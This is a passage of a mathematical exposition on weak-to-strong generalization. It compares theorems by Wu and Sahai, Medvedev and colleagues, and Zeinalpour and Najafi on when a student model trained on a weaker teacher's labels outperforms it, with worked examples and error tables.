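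The accuracy depends only on their ratio. The point $(x_*, g)$ lies in a uniformly random direction in the plane. Given that the true class is positive, its angle $\theta$ from the $x_*$ axis is uniform between −90 and 90 degrees. The score is positive when $\text{SU}\cos\theta + \text{CN}\sin\theta > 0$, or $\tan\theta > -\text{SU}/\text{CN}$. The negative class gives the same result by symmetry, so

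$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac1\pi\arctan\frac{\text{SU}}{\text{CN}}.$$

In the running example, the teacher's survival is 0.9 and its contamination is 0.3, the square root of its tail energy of 0.09. Their ratio of 3 gives an accuracy of 89.8 percent, which matches the teacher's classification error of 10.2 percent. Accuracy approaches 100 percent as the ratio grows without limit and 50 percent as it shrinks to zero.

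Wu and Sahai estimate both quantities by showing that the training inputs are nearly perpendicular and have squared length close to $d$. The matrix $XX^\top$ is then close to $d$ times the identity, so the minimum-norm interpolator is close to $X^\top y/d$, the sum of the inputs weighted by their labels and divided by $d$. Most of the technical work in the proof is bounding the error of this approximation when the labels come from an imperfect teacher.

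For the teacher, the true labels reinforce one another along the signal direction, so the survival is of order $\lambda_F\,n/d = n^{1-q_{\text{w}}-r_{\text{w}}}$, with the teacher's own values of $\lambda_F$ and $d$. Along any other direction, the labels mostly cancel and leave a random sum of order $\sqrt{n}$. Adding up the contributions of all the other directions, the ratio of survival to contamination is of order

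$$n^{\min\{1-r_{\text{w}},\;\tau_{\text{weak}}\}/2}, \qquad \tau_{\text{weak}} = p_{\text{w}} + 1 - 2(q_{\text{w}} + r_{\text{w}}).$$

Since $r_{\text{w}} < 1$, the sign of $\tau_{\text{weak}}$ determines the outcome. If $\tau_{\text{weak}}$ is negative, the teacher's accuracy falls toward 50 percent as $n$ grows.

Such a teacher is still slightly better than chance. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between its score and the true signal. The sum over $m$ weak labels then contains a signal of order $\rho\,m$, and the student's survival is of order $\rho\,\lambda_F\,m/d$, now with the student's $\lambda_F$ and $d$. The contamination from fitting the labels grows only like $\sqrt{m}$, so their ratio is of order

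$$\frac{\text{SU}}{\text{CN}} \sim \rho\; n^{(u - 1 + \min\{1-r,\;\tau_{\text{strong}}\})/2}, \qquad \tau_{\text{strong}} = p + 1 - 2(q+r).$$

More weak labels therefore help the student, as long as the approximation holds.

The student also inherits some of the teacher's mistakes, most of which lie outside the favored directions. These mistakes enter the student's score with a factor of order $m/d$, while the signal enters with a factor of order $\lambda_F\,m/d$. Interpolation thus reduces the teacher's mistakes relative to the signal by a factor of about $\lambda_F$. A proof of benign overfitting on weak labels has to show such a reduction. Fitting the labels also adds new errors, but these shrink relative to the signal as $m$ grows.

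### The theorems

The main theorem of Wu and Sahai applies under these conditions:

- The true class is the sign of the coordinate along one favored direction of the student's features.
- The teacher's and student's features follow the subset ensemble, with all sizes scaled relative to $n$.
- $q_{\text{w}} + r_{\text{w}} > 1$ and $q + r > u$.
- There are not too many weak labels: $u < \tfrac12\big(p + 1 + q + r - (q_{\text{w}} + r_{\text{w}})\big)$.

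As $n$ grows, the theorem gives the following limits for the student's classification error:

$$\text{error} \to \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } u > q_{\text{w}} + r_{\text{w}} - \min\{1-r,\;\tau_{\text{strong}}\},\\[2pt] \tfrac12 & \text{if } u < q_{\text{w}} + r_{\text{w}} - \min\{1-r,\;\tau_{\text{strong}}\}.\end{cases}$$

The inequalities in the third condition exclude cases that earlier work on benign overfitting had already settled. The fourth condition keeps an error term in the proof small. Wu and Sahai call this condition technical but believe it is essentially tight.

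A further theorem adds the condition $\tau_{\text{weak}} < 0$, so that the teacher's error goes to one half while the student's goes to zero. Some value of $u$ meets all the requirements as long as

$$p + 1 - (q + r + q_{\text{w}} + r_{\text{w}}) > 0.$$

The student's improvement over the teacher in classification error can therefore approach 0.5, the largest possible when the teacher does no worse than chance. The result does not extend to squared error, because both models' scores shrink toward zero on new inputs and their squared errors stay close to 1. It is therefore consistent with limits on how far a student can reduce squared error.

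The student can also succeed where the same strong model would fail if it trained on the $n$ true labels. For example, suppose the student has exponents $(2.4, 1.2, 0.6)$ and the teacher has $(1.3, 0.9, 0.3)$. Then $\tau_{\text{strong}} = -0.2$ and $\tau_{\text{weak}} = -0.1$, so both models are near chance when they train on $n$ true labels. The theorem still guarantees that the student succeeds when it trains on $n^u$ weak labels, for any $u$ between 1.4 and 1.8.

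This success depends on the faint signal in the weak labels, not on finding the favored directions in the unlabeled inputs. Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding high-variance directions, fails in this setting when $q + r > u$.

### A worked example

Let the student have exponents $(p, q, r) = (2, 1, 0.3)$ and the teacher $(1.8, 1.2, 0.3)$. The student has $n^2$ features, and each of its $n^{0.3}$ favored directions has variance $n^{0.7}$. The teacher has $n^{1.8}$ features and also has $n^{0.3}$ favored directions, but each has variance $n^{0.3}$.

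| Quantity or condition | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| $q_{\text{w}} + r_{\text{w}} > 1$ | $1.5 > 1$ |
| $u < q + r$ | $u < 1.3$ |
| Upper limit on weak labels | $u < 1.4$ |
| $\tau_{\text{weak}}$ | $1.8 + 1 - 3 = -0.2$, so the teacher approaches chance |
| $\min\{1-r,\;\tau_{\text{strong}}\}$ | $\min\{0.7,\;0.4\} = 0.4$ |
| Theorem's threshold for success | $u = 1.5 - 0.4 = 1.1$ |
| $p + 1 - (q + r + q_{\text{w}} + r_{\text{w}})$ | $3 - 2.8 = 0.2 > 0$ |

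The theorem correctly predicts that the student succeeds for $u$ between 1.1 and 1.3, but it wrongly predicts that the student fails for $u$ between 1 and 1.1.

The discrepancy arises in the proof, where Wu and Sahai describe the weak labels by the direction of the teacher's weight vector. The labels are actually the signs of the teacher's scores, in which each weight multiplies a feature. A favored feature has a larger standard deviation, which increases its influence on the score beyond that of its weight alone. The proof therefore underestimates the correlation $\rho$ between the teacher's score and the true signal, giving it the order $n^{(1-q_{\text{w}}-r_{\text{w}})/2}$, which is $n^{-0.25}$ here. The teacher's ratio of survival to contamination gives the correct order, $n^{\tau_{\text{weak}}/2} = n^{-0.1}$.

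With this value, the student's ratio is of order $n^{(u-0.8)/2}$, which grows for every $u$ between 1 and 1.3. The student in the example therefore succeeds over the whole range. For a teacher near chance, the corrected threshold is

$$u = 1 - \tau_{\text{weak}} - \min\{1-r,\;\tau_{\text{strong}}\}.$$

This correction follows from the paper's definitions, but the published theorem has the higher threshold. The thresholds coincide only in the limit where $p_{\text{w}}$ approaches $q_{\text{w}} + r_{\text{w}}$ and the teacher's favored directions lose their extra variance. The simulations that Wu and Sahai plot beside the theorem use a teacher at exactly this limit, so they could not show the difference.

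A failing phase still exists for weaker teachers. If $q_{\text{w}}$ rises from 1.2 to 1.35 in the example, $\tau_{\text{weak}}$ falls to −0.5 and the corrected threshold is 1.1, whereas the published threshold would be 1.25. The student then fails for $u$ between 1 and 1.1 and succeeds for $u$ between 1.1 and 1.3.

The following estimates for the original example use the leading terms of survival and contamination, including their constants:

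| True labels $n$ | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy, $u = 1.05$ | Student's accuracy, $u = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 56% | 91% | 96% |
| One billion | 53% | 96% | 99% |

The column for $u = 1.05$ lies in the range where the published theorem predicts failure, yet the student's accuracy rises with $n$. The accuracies approach their limits slowly. With a million true labels, the student has a trillion features and, at $u = 1.05$, about two million weak labels, but the teacher is still visibly better than chance.

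The corrected correlation also affects Wu and Sahai's conclusion, drawn from the theorem, that a strong model cannot improve by training on its own labels. Suppose the teacher and student both have exponents $(2, 1.3, 0.3)$. The teacher is near chance, since $\tau_{\text{weak}} = -0.2$, but the corrected threshold is 1.4 and the student succeeds for $u$ between 1.4 and 1.6. The student in this model therefore does not always need better features than the teacher to outperform it.

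### Limits of the result

Each theorem applies as $n$ goes to infinity, so real data sets need not show a sharp jump from chance to near-perfect accuracy. In their simulations, Wu and Sahai gave the teacher 50 true labels and the student between 50 and about 160 weak labels. They trained eight teachers per setting and 16 students per teacher, and tested each model on 100 new inputs. The student's accuracy increased gradually with the number of weak labels.

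Wu and Sahai also tested a classifier that averages the training inputs of a class, which resembles the first few steps of gradient descent. It did significantly better than the minimum-norm interpolator, and they connect this result to the practical benefits of early stopping. The proof gives no reason to expect interpolation to do better than averaging, since it works by showing that the interpolator is close to a label-weighted sum of the inputs. Fitting every label does the student little harm when $n$ is very large, but it clearly hurt performance at the sizes they simulated.

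The assumption that the target lies along one eigenvector of the student's covariance matters more. The favored directions all have the same variance, so any combination of them is also an eigenvector, but a combination of directions with different variances is not. Suppose half of the target's energy is on a favored direction and half is on one of the others. The student learns the favored half much faster and, with far fewer labels than features, learns almost nothing of the other half. Survival and contamination are then about equal, and accuracy levels off near 75 percent. Wu and Sahai expect that real targets rarely align with an eigenvector, and that more weak labels would therefore move the error between intermediate levels rather than from one half to zero.

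They assume Gaussian features to make the analysis tractable. They suggest that the proof could extend to other distributions with similarly light tails and, in principle, to more complicated relationships between the two models' features, though the latter would probably take considerable work.

Wu and Sahai extend the theorem to tasks in which an input can have several labels, and the thresholds stay the same. The extension suggests that weak labels have an advantage when there are many classes. If each true label names only one class, most classes have very few positive examples. A weak teacher avoids this problem by giving a separate yes-or-no answer for every class, so a student can succeed in some settings where it would fail with the same number of true single-class labels.

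Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate the teacher once weak labels far outnumber features, a case the theorem does not cover. They also expect imitation in some cases where features still outnumber labels. If the student's features had a third, intermediate level of variance and most of the teacher's mistakes lay there, a student with enough weak labels would learn those mistakes along with the signal. The student would still beat the teacher over some range of label counts, and lower variance at the intermediate level would widen that range.

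## How large the gain can be: a quadratic ceiling and a near-random teacher

In Wu and Sahai's setting, a student model classifies almost every input correctly after learning from a teacher that is only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Medvedev and colleagues prove that squared error can't improve this much under a broad class of training methods. With these methods, the student's error can approach zero only if the teacher's does, and if the teacher barely improves on always predicting zero, the student does little better.

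### The quadratic lower bound

The theorem assumes that the target has energy at most 1 and that both models satisfy a condition called shrinkage optimality, defined below. Then

$$L_{\text{ST}} \;\ge\; \frac{\big(\sqrt{1+3L_{\text{TE}}}-\sqrt{1-L_{\text{TE}}}\big)^2}{4} \;\ge\; \frac34\,L_{\text{TE}}^2.$$

This sets a lower bound on the student's error and therefore limits the gain. The middle expression is close to $L_{\text{TE}}^2$ when the teacher's error is small, but is exactly $\tfrac{3}{4}L_{\text{TE}}^2$ at $L_{\text{TE}} = 2/3$.

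In the running example, the teacher's error is 0.10 and the floor is 0.0092. The best stopping time gives an error of 0.0106, so early stopping achieves about 98 percent of the largest gain that the theorem allows.

The student's error can be quadratic in the teacher's even when the teacher's error does not approach zero. In a linear network with one signal direction, Medvedev and colleagues let the dimension and the teacher's width grow together so that the teacher's error, $L_{\text{TE}}$, stays near a constant. With probability at least 0.99, the student's error is at most $100\,L_{\text{TE}}^2$. Because of the factor of 100, this bound guarantees a gain only if the teacher's error is below 0.01.

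### Shrinkage optimality and its geometry

A predictor $\hat f$ is shrinkage-optimal with respect to a training target $g$ if scaling it down never brings it closer to $g$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - g)^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(\alpha \hat f - g)^2\big] \quad\text{for all } 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The right side is quadratic in $\alpha$, so the condition holds exactly when its slope at $\alpha = 1$ is zero or negative. This means that the predictor's energy, $\mathbb{E}[\hat f^2]$, is at most its overlap with $g$, $\mathbb{E}[\hat f g]$.

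If one treats functions as vectors whose squared length is their energy, the same inequality becomes

$$\big\|\hat f - \tfrac12 g\big\| \le \tfrac12\|g\|.$$

The predictor therefore lies in a ball whose diameter runs from zero to $g$. The teacher's ball has a diameter from zero to the target, and the student's smaller ball has a diameter from zero to the teacher. Unless the teacher is perfect, the target lies outside the student's ball, so the student's error is at least the squared distance from the target to the nearest point of that ball.

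For a best-fitting teacher, the energy and the overlap with the target both equal $1 - L_{\text{TE}}$. The student's ball has radius $\tfrac12\sqrt{1-L_{\text{TE}}}$, and its center is at distance $\tfrac12\sqrt{1+3L_{\text{TE}}}$ from the target. Subtracting the radius from this distance and squaring the result gives the theorem's formula. Any other shrinkage-optimal teacher with the same error has less energy, which raises the floor.

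In the running example, the radius is 0.474 and the center is 0.570 from the target, which leaves a gap of 0.096. The nearest point has a signal coefficient of 0.908, slightly above the teacher's 0.9. A stopped student cannot reach that point because the student's signal coefficient never exceeds 0.9, so its error is at least 0.01.

Oliveira and Paquette prove the corresponding bound, $L_{\text{ST}} \ge L_{\text{TE}}^2$, for their formulas at every stopping time. On average, the teacher misses a fraction $\nu/(\lambda_i+\nu)$ of the target's coefficient along direction $i$, and the student cannot recover it. The student's error is therefore at least the average of the squared fractions, weighted by the target's energy in each direction. This is at least the square of the fractions' weighted average, and that weighted average is the teacher's error.

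### Which training rules the theorem covers

Shrinkage optimality holds for several standard ways of training on unlimited data:

- **Gradient flow from zero, stopped at any time or run forever.** It multiplies each component of the training target by a factor $c_i$ between 0 and 1. Since $c_i^2 \le c_i$, the energy cannot exceed the overlap.
- **A convex penalty that is smallest at zero, such as a ridge penalty.** Scaling a predictor down cannot increase the penalty. If it also reduced the training error, the original predictor would not have minimized their sum.
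- **The best fit within a convex class that contains zero.** The class also contains every scaled-down version of the predictor, so none of them can fit better. The best-fitting teacher is an example.

As long as the output weights start at zero, the floor is the same for any student features, even if they come from pretraining or align perfectly with the target. Replacing early stopping with a ridge penalty does not lower it either.

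### Chains of students

One could try to get around the limit by training a chain of students, each on the previous one. The theorem does not directly cover this case, because the second student need not be shrinkage-optimal with respect to the original teacher.

However, a shrinkage-optimal predictor never has more energy than its training target, so energy cannot increase along the chain. Every student stays within distance $\sqrt{1-L_{\text{TE}}}$ of zero, while a target of energy 1 is at distance 1. Medvedev and colleagues conclude that every student in the chain satisfies

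$$L_{\text{ST}} \ge \big(1-\sqrt{1-L_{\text{TE}}}\big)^2 \ge \tfrac14\,L_{\text{TE}}^2.$$

| Teacher's squared error | Floor for one student | Floor for any chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000099 | 0.000025 |
| 0.10 | 0.0092 | 0.0026 |
| 0.50 | 0.191 | 0.086 |
| 0.90 | 0.646 | 0.468 |
| 0.99 | 0.895 | 0.810 |

A chain can approach its lower floor if each student has a single feature that points slightly closer to the target than the previous model does. Each student then loses very little energy as the chain turns toward the target. In the running example, two such students reduce the error to 0.0057, and ten reduce it to 0.0032. But choosing these features requires knowing the target. If every student instead trains on the example's 1,001 coordinates with early stopping, the chain's error cannot fall below 0.01, because repeated filtering never restores missing signal.

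### Why a near-random teacher can have a near-perfect student

The result of Wu and Sahai differs from the squared-error theorem in three ways: the error is classification error, the teacher interpolates a finite set of true labels, and the student interpolates a finite set of weak labels. The following analysis of these differences goes beyond what either paper proves.

The difference in error measure is enough to resolve the conflict. Consider a predictor that outputs 0.05 times the signal plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.005. Its squared error is 0.9025, close to that of always predicting zero. But its signal is ten times as large as its noise, so it classifies about 97 percent of inputs correctly.

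Such a student can be shrinkage-optimal. Let $c$ be the overlap between the teacher and a target $f^*$ of energy 1, and suppose $c > 0$. The student $c f^*$ has energy $c^2$, which equals its overlap with the teacher, so it is shrinkage-optimal. It classifies every input correctly even if the teacher is close to chance, but its squared error is $(1-c)^2$, which is close to 1 when $c$ is small.

Early stopping can produce nearly this student. Suppose the spectrum has one signal direction of variance 1 and $D$ tail directions of variance $D^{-2/3}$, as in the running example when $D = 1{,}000$. The teacher has one random feature, whose signal and tail energies equal their averages, 1 and $D^{1/3}$. The student trains on unlimited weak labels and stops at $t = 1$.

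| Tail directions | Teacher's squared error | Student's squared error | Theorem's floor | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 0.909 | 0.888 | 0.663 | 59.7% | 98.4% |
| One million | 0.990 | 0.988 | 0.896 | 53.2% | 99.95% |
| One billion | 0.9990 | 0.9987 | 0.968 | 51.0% | 99.998% |

The teacher's accuracy approaches chance while the student's approaches 100%, even though this example satisfies every assumption of the squared-error theorem. The student's squared error is barely lower than the teacher's because the student removes nearly all of the teacher's tail but keeps the teacher's tiny signal coefficient.

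The same thing happens in Wu and Sahai's model. Their student's signal coefficient is at most of order $n^{u-q-r}$, and their theorem requires $q + r > u$, so the coefficient goes to zero as $n$ grows. In the previous section's worked example with a million true labels and $u = 1.2$, the student is about 96 percent accurate, but its signal coefficient is about 0.03. Its squared error against the signal coordinate is about 0.94.

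*Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2020) had already found this split for minimum-norm interpolators trained on true labels. In its two-level feature model, which Wu and Sahai adopted, good regression requires roughly $q + r < 1$. When $q + r$ is larger, squared error approaches that of always predicting zero, but classification still succeeds as long as $q + r < (p+1)/2$. Muthukumar and colleagues attribute the large regression error mainly to shrinkage of the signal, because the model always has enough low-variance directions to absorb label noise harmlessly.

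Knowing the target's energy makes this shrinkage easy to undo. In the running example, the student stopped at $t = 7.5$ has an error of 0.0106. Scaling its outputs up to an energy of 1 reduces the error to about 0.0006, far below the floor of 0.0092. The rescaled student is no longer shrinkage-optimal, because it has more energy than its teacher. For this student, the quadratic ceiling comes almost entirely from the shrinkage.

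### Does the teacher's finite sample matter?

A teacher that interpolates a finite sample is not the best fit to the whole distribution, but the theorem requires only shrinkage optimality. For Wu and Sahai's near-chance teacher, the signal coefficient is of order $n^{1-q_{\text{w}}-r_{\text{w}}}$ and the contamination energy is of order $n^{1-p_{\text{w}}}$. Their model requires $p_{\text{w}} > q_{\text{w}} + r_{\text{w}}$, so for large $n$ the teacher's energy is much smaller than its overlap with the signal. Its raw scores are therefore shrinkage-optimal. This means that training on a finite sample does not explain why the two results are compatible.

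Hard labels do break the condition, because a label of 1 or −1 has energy 1, far more than its small overlap with the target. But this does not explain the student's success either, since training on raw scores instead leaves Wu and Sahai's rates unchanged.

In other settings, the squared-error ceiling can disappear when the teacher is badly trained. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a teacher trained with a ridge penalty on a finite sample of noisy true labels. If the penalty is too small, the teacher fits so much noise that its error does not shrink as the sample grows. A well-tuned student trained only on this teacher's labels can still reach the minimax rate, the fastest that any method can guarantee over the whole class of targets. The student's error then goes to zero while the teacher's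 does not, so no bound of the form $L_{\text{ST}} \ge \tfrac34 L_{\text{TE}}^2$ can hold.

A variant of the running example shows why. Suppose noise gives the teacher a signal coefficient of 1 and tail energy of 1. Its error is 1, no better than always predicting zero. Its energy is 2 but its overlap with the target is 1, so it is not shrinkage-optimal, and halving all its outputs would halve its error. An early-stopped student can do much better by keeping the signal and dropping most of the tail, which brings its error to about 0.002 at $t = 4$.

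The improvement Wu and colleagues found depends on the teacher being poorly tuned. If the teacher has the best possible penalty and width, no student in their model improves on the teacher's rate. Their proof that the formula for the student's error is accurate also covers only some of these cases, including ones where the minimax rate is very slow. In simulations with 20,000 features, however, the formula closely matched the measured errors, including in a case where the teacher's error stayed flat and the student's fell at the minimax rate.

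### Does the student's finite sample matter?

A student that fits a finite sample need not be shrinkage-optimal on the whole distribution, and if it isn't, its error can fall below the floor by luck. Suppose a student in the running example can use only the signal coordinate and gets one weak label, for an input with signal coordinate 1. If the teacher's tail adds 0.1, the label is 1, so the student learns a signal coefficient of 1 and has no error. The theorem does not apply because the student's energy is 1 but its overlap with the teacher is 0.9. With many labels, the tail's contributions average out and this student's coefficient approaches 0.9.

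Luck of this kind does not explain Wu and Sahai's result. If their student trains on raw scores, its signal coefficient is the teacher's times a factor of order $n^{u-q-r}$, which goes to zero. When the student succeeds, almost all of its energy comes from this signal, so it is much smaller than the student's overlap with the teacher. Both models are then shrinkage-optimal for large $n$, and both theorems apply to the same pair.

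### Students that start from pretrained output weights

The lower bound requires that training start from zero, or that the penalty or the class of predictors be centered on zero or at least compatible with it. A student with pretrained features meets this requirement if its output weights are new and start at zero, but not if it continues training its pretrained output weights or is penalized for moving away from them.

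Medvedev and colleagues point out that such a student can be arbitrarily better than its teacher. In the extreme case, the pretrained model already does the task better than the teacher and has nothing to learn from the weak labels. Suppose the student in the running example starts with a signal coefficient of 0.99 and no tail. Its error is 0.0001 before training, and training on the weak labels only pulls it toward the teacher.

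The student can also beat the floor when it starts out worse than the teacher. Suppose pretraining gives it the right direction but the wrong scale, with a signal coefficient of 1.5 and no tail, so its initial error is 0.25. Training on the weak labels moves the coefficient toward the teacher's 0.9, passing the correct value of 1 at about $t = 1.8$. By then the student has picked up very little of the teacher's tail, and its error is about 0.00003, roughly 300 times smaller than the floor for a student that starts from zero.

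## Students trained to convergence on limited labels or features

Most proofs that a student can outperform its teacher give the student something the teacher lacks, such as more features, better features or early stopping. Zeinalpour and Najafi study a student with none of these advantages. Their teacher and student use the same $d$ features and the same training rule, and both train to convergence without a penalty. The only difference is that the teacher fits $n$ noisy true labels, while the student fits the teacher's raw scores on $m$ new inputs. The student can still outperform the teacher because, when $m$ is small enough, it learns only part of what the teacher has learned.

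### The student is a projection of the teacher

Let $\theta_{\text{TE}}$ be the teacher's weights and let the rows of $X$ be the student's training inputs. The weak labels are then $X\theta_{\text{TE}}$. Putting them into the formula for the minimum-norm interpolator gives

$$\theta_{\text{ST}} = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} X\,\theta_{\text{TE}} = P\,\theta_{\text{TE}},$$

where $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the $m$ inputs. The student keeps the part of the teacher's weight vector that lies in this span and loses the rest.

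When $m \ge d$, $P$ is the identity and the student copies the teacher, so the student can outperform the teacher only if $m < d$. Because the student has already converged, longer training makes no difference, and only more labels can bring it closer to copying the teacher.

The span of the inputs is random, but it leans toward high-variance directions. In any given sample, the share of direction $i$ that the student keeps is

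$$\frac{\lambda_i q_i}{1 + \lambda_i q_i},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the direction's variance and $q_i$ depends on the sample and on the other directions' variances, but not on $\lambda_i$ itself. A direction with more variance therefore keeps a larger share on average. Zeinalpour and Najafi show that every expected share is strictly between 0 and 1 and that the shares add up to $m$, the dimension of the span.

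In the running example, the tail makes the inputs nearly perpendicular to one another and contributes about 10 to each input's squared length, so $q_i$ is about $m/10$ for the signal direction. With 150 labels, the student keeps roughly 15/16 of the teacher's signal coefficient. The fractions kept across all directions sum to 150, which leaves about 149 for the 1,000 tail directions, or about 15 percent each.

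### When every direction has the same variance

If all the variances are equal, the projection has no preferred direction and its average is $m/d$ times the identity. With variances of 1, and because $\|P\theta\|^2 = \theta^\top P\theta$ for any projection, the student's expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|P\theta_{\text{TE}} - \theta^*\|^2 = \|\theta^*\|^2 + \frac{m}{d}\Big(\|\theta_{\text{TE}}\|^2 - 2\,\theta_{\text{TE}}^\top\theta^*\Big),$$

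where $\theta^*$ holds the target's weights. Let $L_0 = \|\theta^*\|^2$ be the error of always predicting zero. The expression then becomes a weighted average:

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{ST}}] = \frac{m}{d}\,L_{\text{TE}} + \Big(1 - \frac{m}{d}\Big)L_0.$$

This identity is exact for any teacher that does not depend on the student's inputs. The expected gain is $(1 - m/d)(L_{\text{TE}} - L_0)$, so it is positive only if the teacher is worse than predicting zero.

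Zeinalpour and Najafi state that a gain cannot occur with equal variances unless one adds a ridge penalty. That is right for any teacher that beats predicting zero, but not for every teacher. A minimum-norm teacher with $n < d - 1$ true labels and noise variance $\sigma^2$ has expected error

$$\Big(1 - \frac{n}{d}\Big)L_0 + \frac{\sigma^2 n}{d - n - 1},$$

which exceeds $L_0$ once $\sigma^2$ is larger than $L_0\,(d-n-1)/d$. Take 1,000 features, 500 true labels, a target of energy 1 and noise variance 1. The teacher's error is about 1.50, and a student with 500 weak labels has an error of about 1.25.

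Such a gain has little value, because the student's expected error is still higher than that of predicting zero. The statement also holds in the equal-variance version of the paper's model when the dimension is large. The target's energy is then $d$, so a fixed amount of noise cannot make the teacher worse than predicting zero unless $n$ is very close to $d$.

### The running example with a limited number of labels

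When variances differ, the standard formula for minimum-norm regression gives the student's error. It starts from the equation that gave the width of the running example's teacher, with the number of labels in place of the number of features:

$$\sum_i r_i = m, \qquad r_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \nu}.$$

Solving for $\nu$ gives the average share $r_i$ that the student keeps of each direction. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the teacher's and the target's coefficients on directions scaled to variance 1, and let $\gamma = \frac1m\sum_i r_i^2$. The formula that Zeinalpour and Najafi use can then be rearranged as

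$$L_{\text{ST}} \approx \sum_i (b_i - r_i a_i)^2 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_i (1 - r_i)^2 a_i^2.$$

The first sum is the error of the average student. Ridge regression with penalty $\nu$ would produce this average student from unlimited weak labels, so a limited sample regularizes the student even though the student fits every label. The second sum is the error added because this regularization comes from a random sample. The part of the teacher that the average student lacks still affects the labels, and the student has to fit it using the directions that its inputs happen to span.

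For the running example, the formula gives the following values. They are asymptotic approximations and are least accurate when $m$ is small.

| Weak labels | Average signal coefficient | Tail energy | Squared error | Gain | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.597 | 0.004 | 0.170 | −0.070 | 3.1% |
| 150 | 0.851 | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.064 | 4.4% |
| 500 | 0.891 | 0.045 | 0.057 | 0.043 | 7.4% |
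| 1,001 or more | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0 | 10.2% |

The student's error falls below its teacher's at about 34 labels and reaches its minimum, 0.036, at about 165. Beyond that, each extra label adds more error from the teacher's tail than it removes by recovering signal. The error stays below 0.06 for any number of labels between 80 and 500. The student's classification error is already well below the teacher's at 20 labels.

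The best gain is about 71 percent of the best gain from early stopping, which reduced the error to 0.0106. With early stopping, the student can learn 99.9 percent of the teacher's signal while taking on less than 1 percent of its tail energy. Interpolation has a worse trade-off because the student needs many more than 10 labels to learn the signal and takes on roughly $m/1000$ of the teacher's tail energy.

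A longer tail removes most of this disadvantage. Suppose the tail has a million directions of variance 0.0001, and the teacher still has signal coefficient 0.9 and tail energy 0.09. A student with 10,000 labels then keeps about 99 percent of the teacher's signal coefficient and 1 percent of its tail energy, and the student's error is about 0.013. This is the regime of benign overfitting, which Wu and Sahai also study, but their student usually has better features than its teacher, while both models here have the same features.

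### How fast the variances fall

The running example has a sharp drop between signal and tail. Zeinalpour and Najafi study a gradual decline instead, with variances

$$\lambda_i = i^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

The target has random weights of equal expected size on all coordinates, so its energy in direction $i$ is also proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. The number of true labels is a fixed fraction of $d$. As $d$ grows, the teacher learns almost the whole target, and its error approaches a constant $V$ that comes entirely from the label noise it has fitted. Nearly all of this error lies in low-variance directions.

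The role of $\alpha$ is easiest to see when $m$ is large but still much smaller than $d$. The student then keeps a share close to zero in the directions that hold the teacher's noise, so the first sum in the error formula vanishes. The second sum does not, because the student still has to fit the noise at its own training inputs. For these variances $\gamma$ approaches $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$, which gives

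$$L_{\text{ST}} \to \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,V = (\alpha - 1)\,V.$$

The student's error is 20 percent lower than the teacher's at $\alpha = 1.8$ and 20 percent higher at $\alpha = 2.2$. A faster decline leaves fewer directions over which the student can spread the noise, so interpolating the labels changes its predictions more.

A student with few labels also misses part of the target. For large $m$, the missing energy is about $c_\alpha m^{1-\alpha}$, where $c_\alpha$ is a constant that depends only on $\alpha$. When $\alpha < 2$, the gain begins where this loss equals the noise that the student removes, $(2-\alpha)V$. Solving for $m$ gives the paper's low-noise threshold:

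$$m_{\text{crit}} \approx \left(\frac{c_\alpha}{(2-\alpha)\,V}\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

The student therefore needs more weak labels to improve on a more accurate teacher. With $\alpha = 1.5$, halving the teacher's noise quadruples the threshold.

The full phase diagram depends on whether the number of weak labels grows with the number of features:

| Decay of the variances | $m$ is a fixed fraction of $d$ | $m$ stays fixed as $d$ grows |
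|---|---|---|
| $1 < \alpha < 2$ | Gain at every fraction below 1 | With low noise, a loss at $m = 1$ and a gain once $m$ is large enough |
| $\alpha = 2$ | Gain at every fraction below 1 | For large $m$, a gain if $V \ge \pi^2/4$ and a loss otherwise |
| $2 < \alpha \le 1+\sqrt2$ | Gain only above a critical fraction | With low noise, no gain at any $m$ |
| $\alpha > 1+\sqrt2$ | Loss at small fractions, only partly resolved at larger ones | Loss for large $m$ at any noise level |

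The behavior changes at $\alpha = 2$, whereas $1+\sqrt2$ is only the largest $\alpha$ that the proof covers. Zeinalpour and Najafi show that the gain just below $m = d$ is positive whenever $(\alpha-1)^2 \le 2$. For larger $\alpha$, the gain near $m = d$ can still be positive, depending on how many true labels the teacher had. When it is, there is again a single critical fraction.

The results in the left column rely on asymptotic formulas for $m$ and $d$ growing together. For the right column, the paper explicitly assumes, but does not prove, that the same formulas hold when $m$ does not grow.

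Gains in this model are smaller than in the running example. If $\alpha = 2$ and the teacher had $d/2$ true labels, the student's error under the limiting formula is about 16 percent below the teacher's at $m = d/2$ and about 21 percent below at $m = d/4$. The student has no large eigenvalue gap to exploit, and the teacher's noise affects directions that also contain part of the target.

### Simulations and split ranges

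Zeinalpour and Najafi simulated four cases with 400 features and 200 true labels, averaging over 1,000 trials. The table compares the predicted and measured numbers of weak labels at which the student outperforms the teacher. It also gives the teacher's approximate error, calculated from the paper's formula, and the error of always predicting zero.

| $\alpha$ | Noise variance | Teacher's error | Error of predicting zero | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
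|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.9 | From 16 labels | From 18 labels |
| 1.8 | 2 | 3.6 | 1.9 | At every $m$ below 400 | At every $m$ below 400 |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | From 34 labels | From 39 labels |
| 2.2 | 2 | 4.1 | 1.5 | Up to 3 labels, and from 29 | Up to 2 labels, and from 30 |

The predictions are close to the measurements even with only a few labels, which supports the unproven assumption. In every case the gain shrinks to zero as $m$ approaches 400. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a similar decline in distillation experiments on language models when the student gets too many teacher labels.

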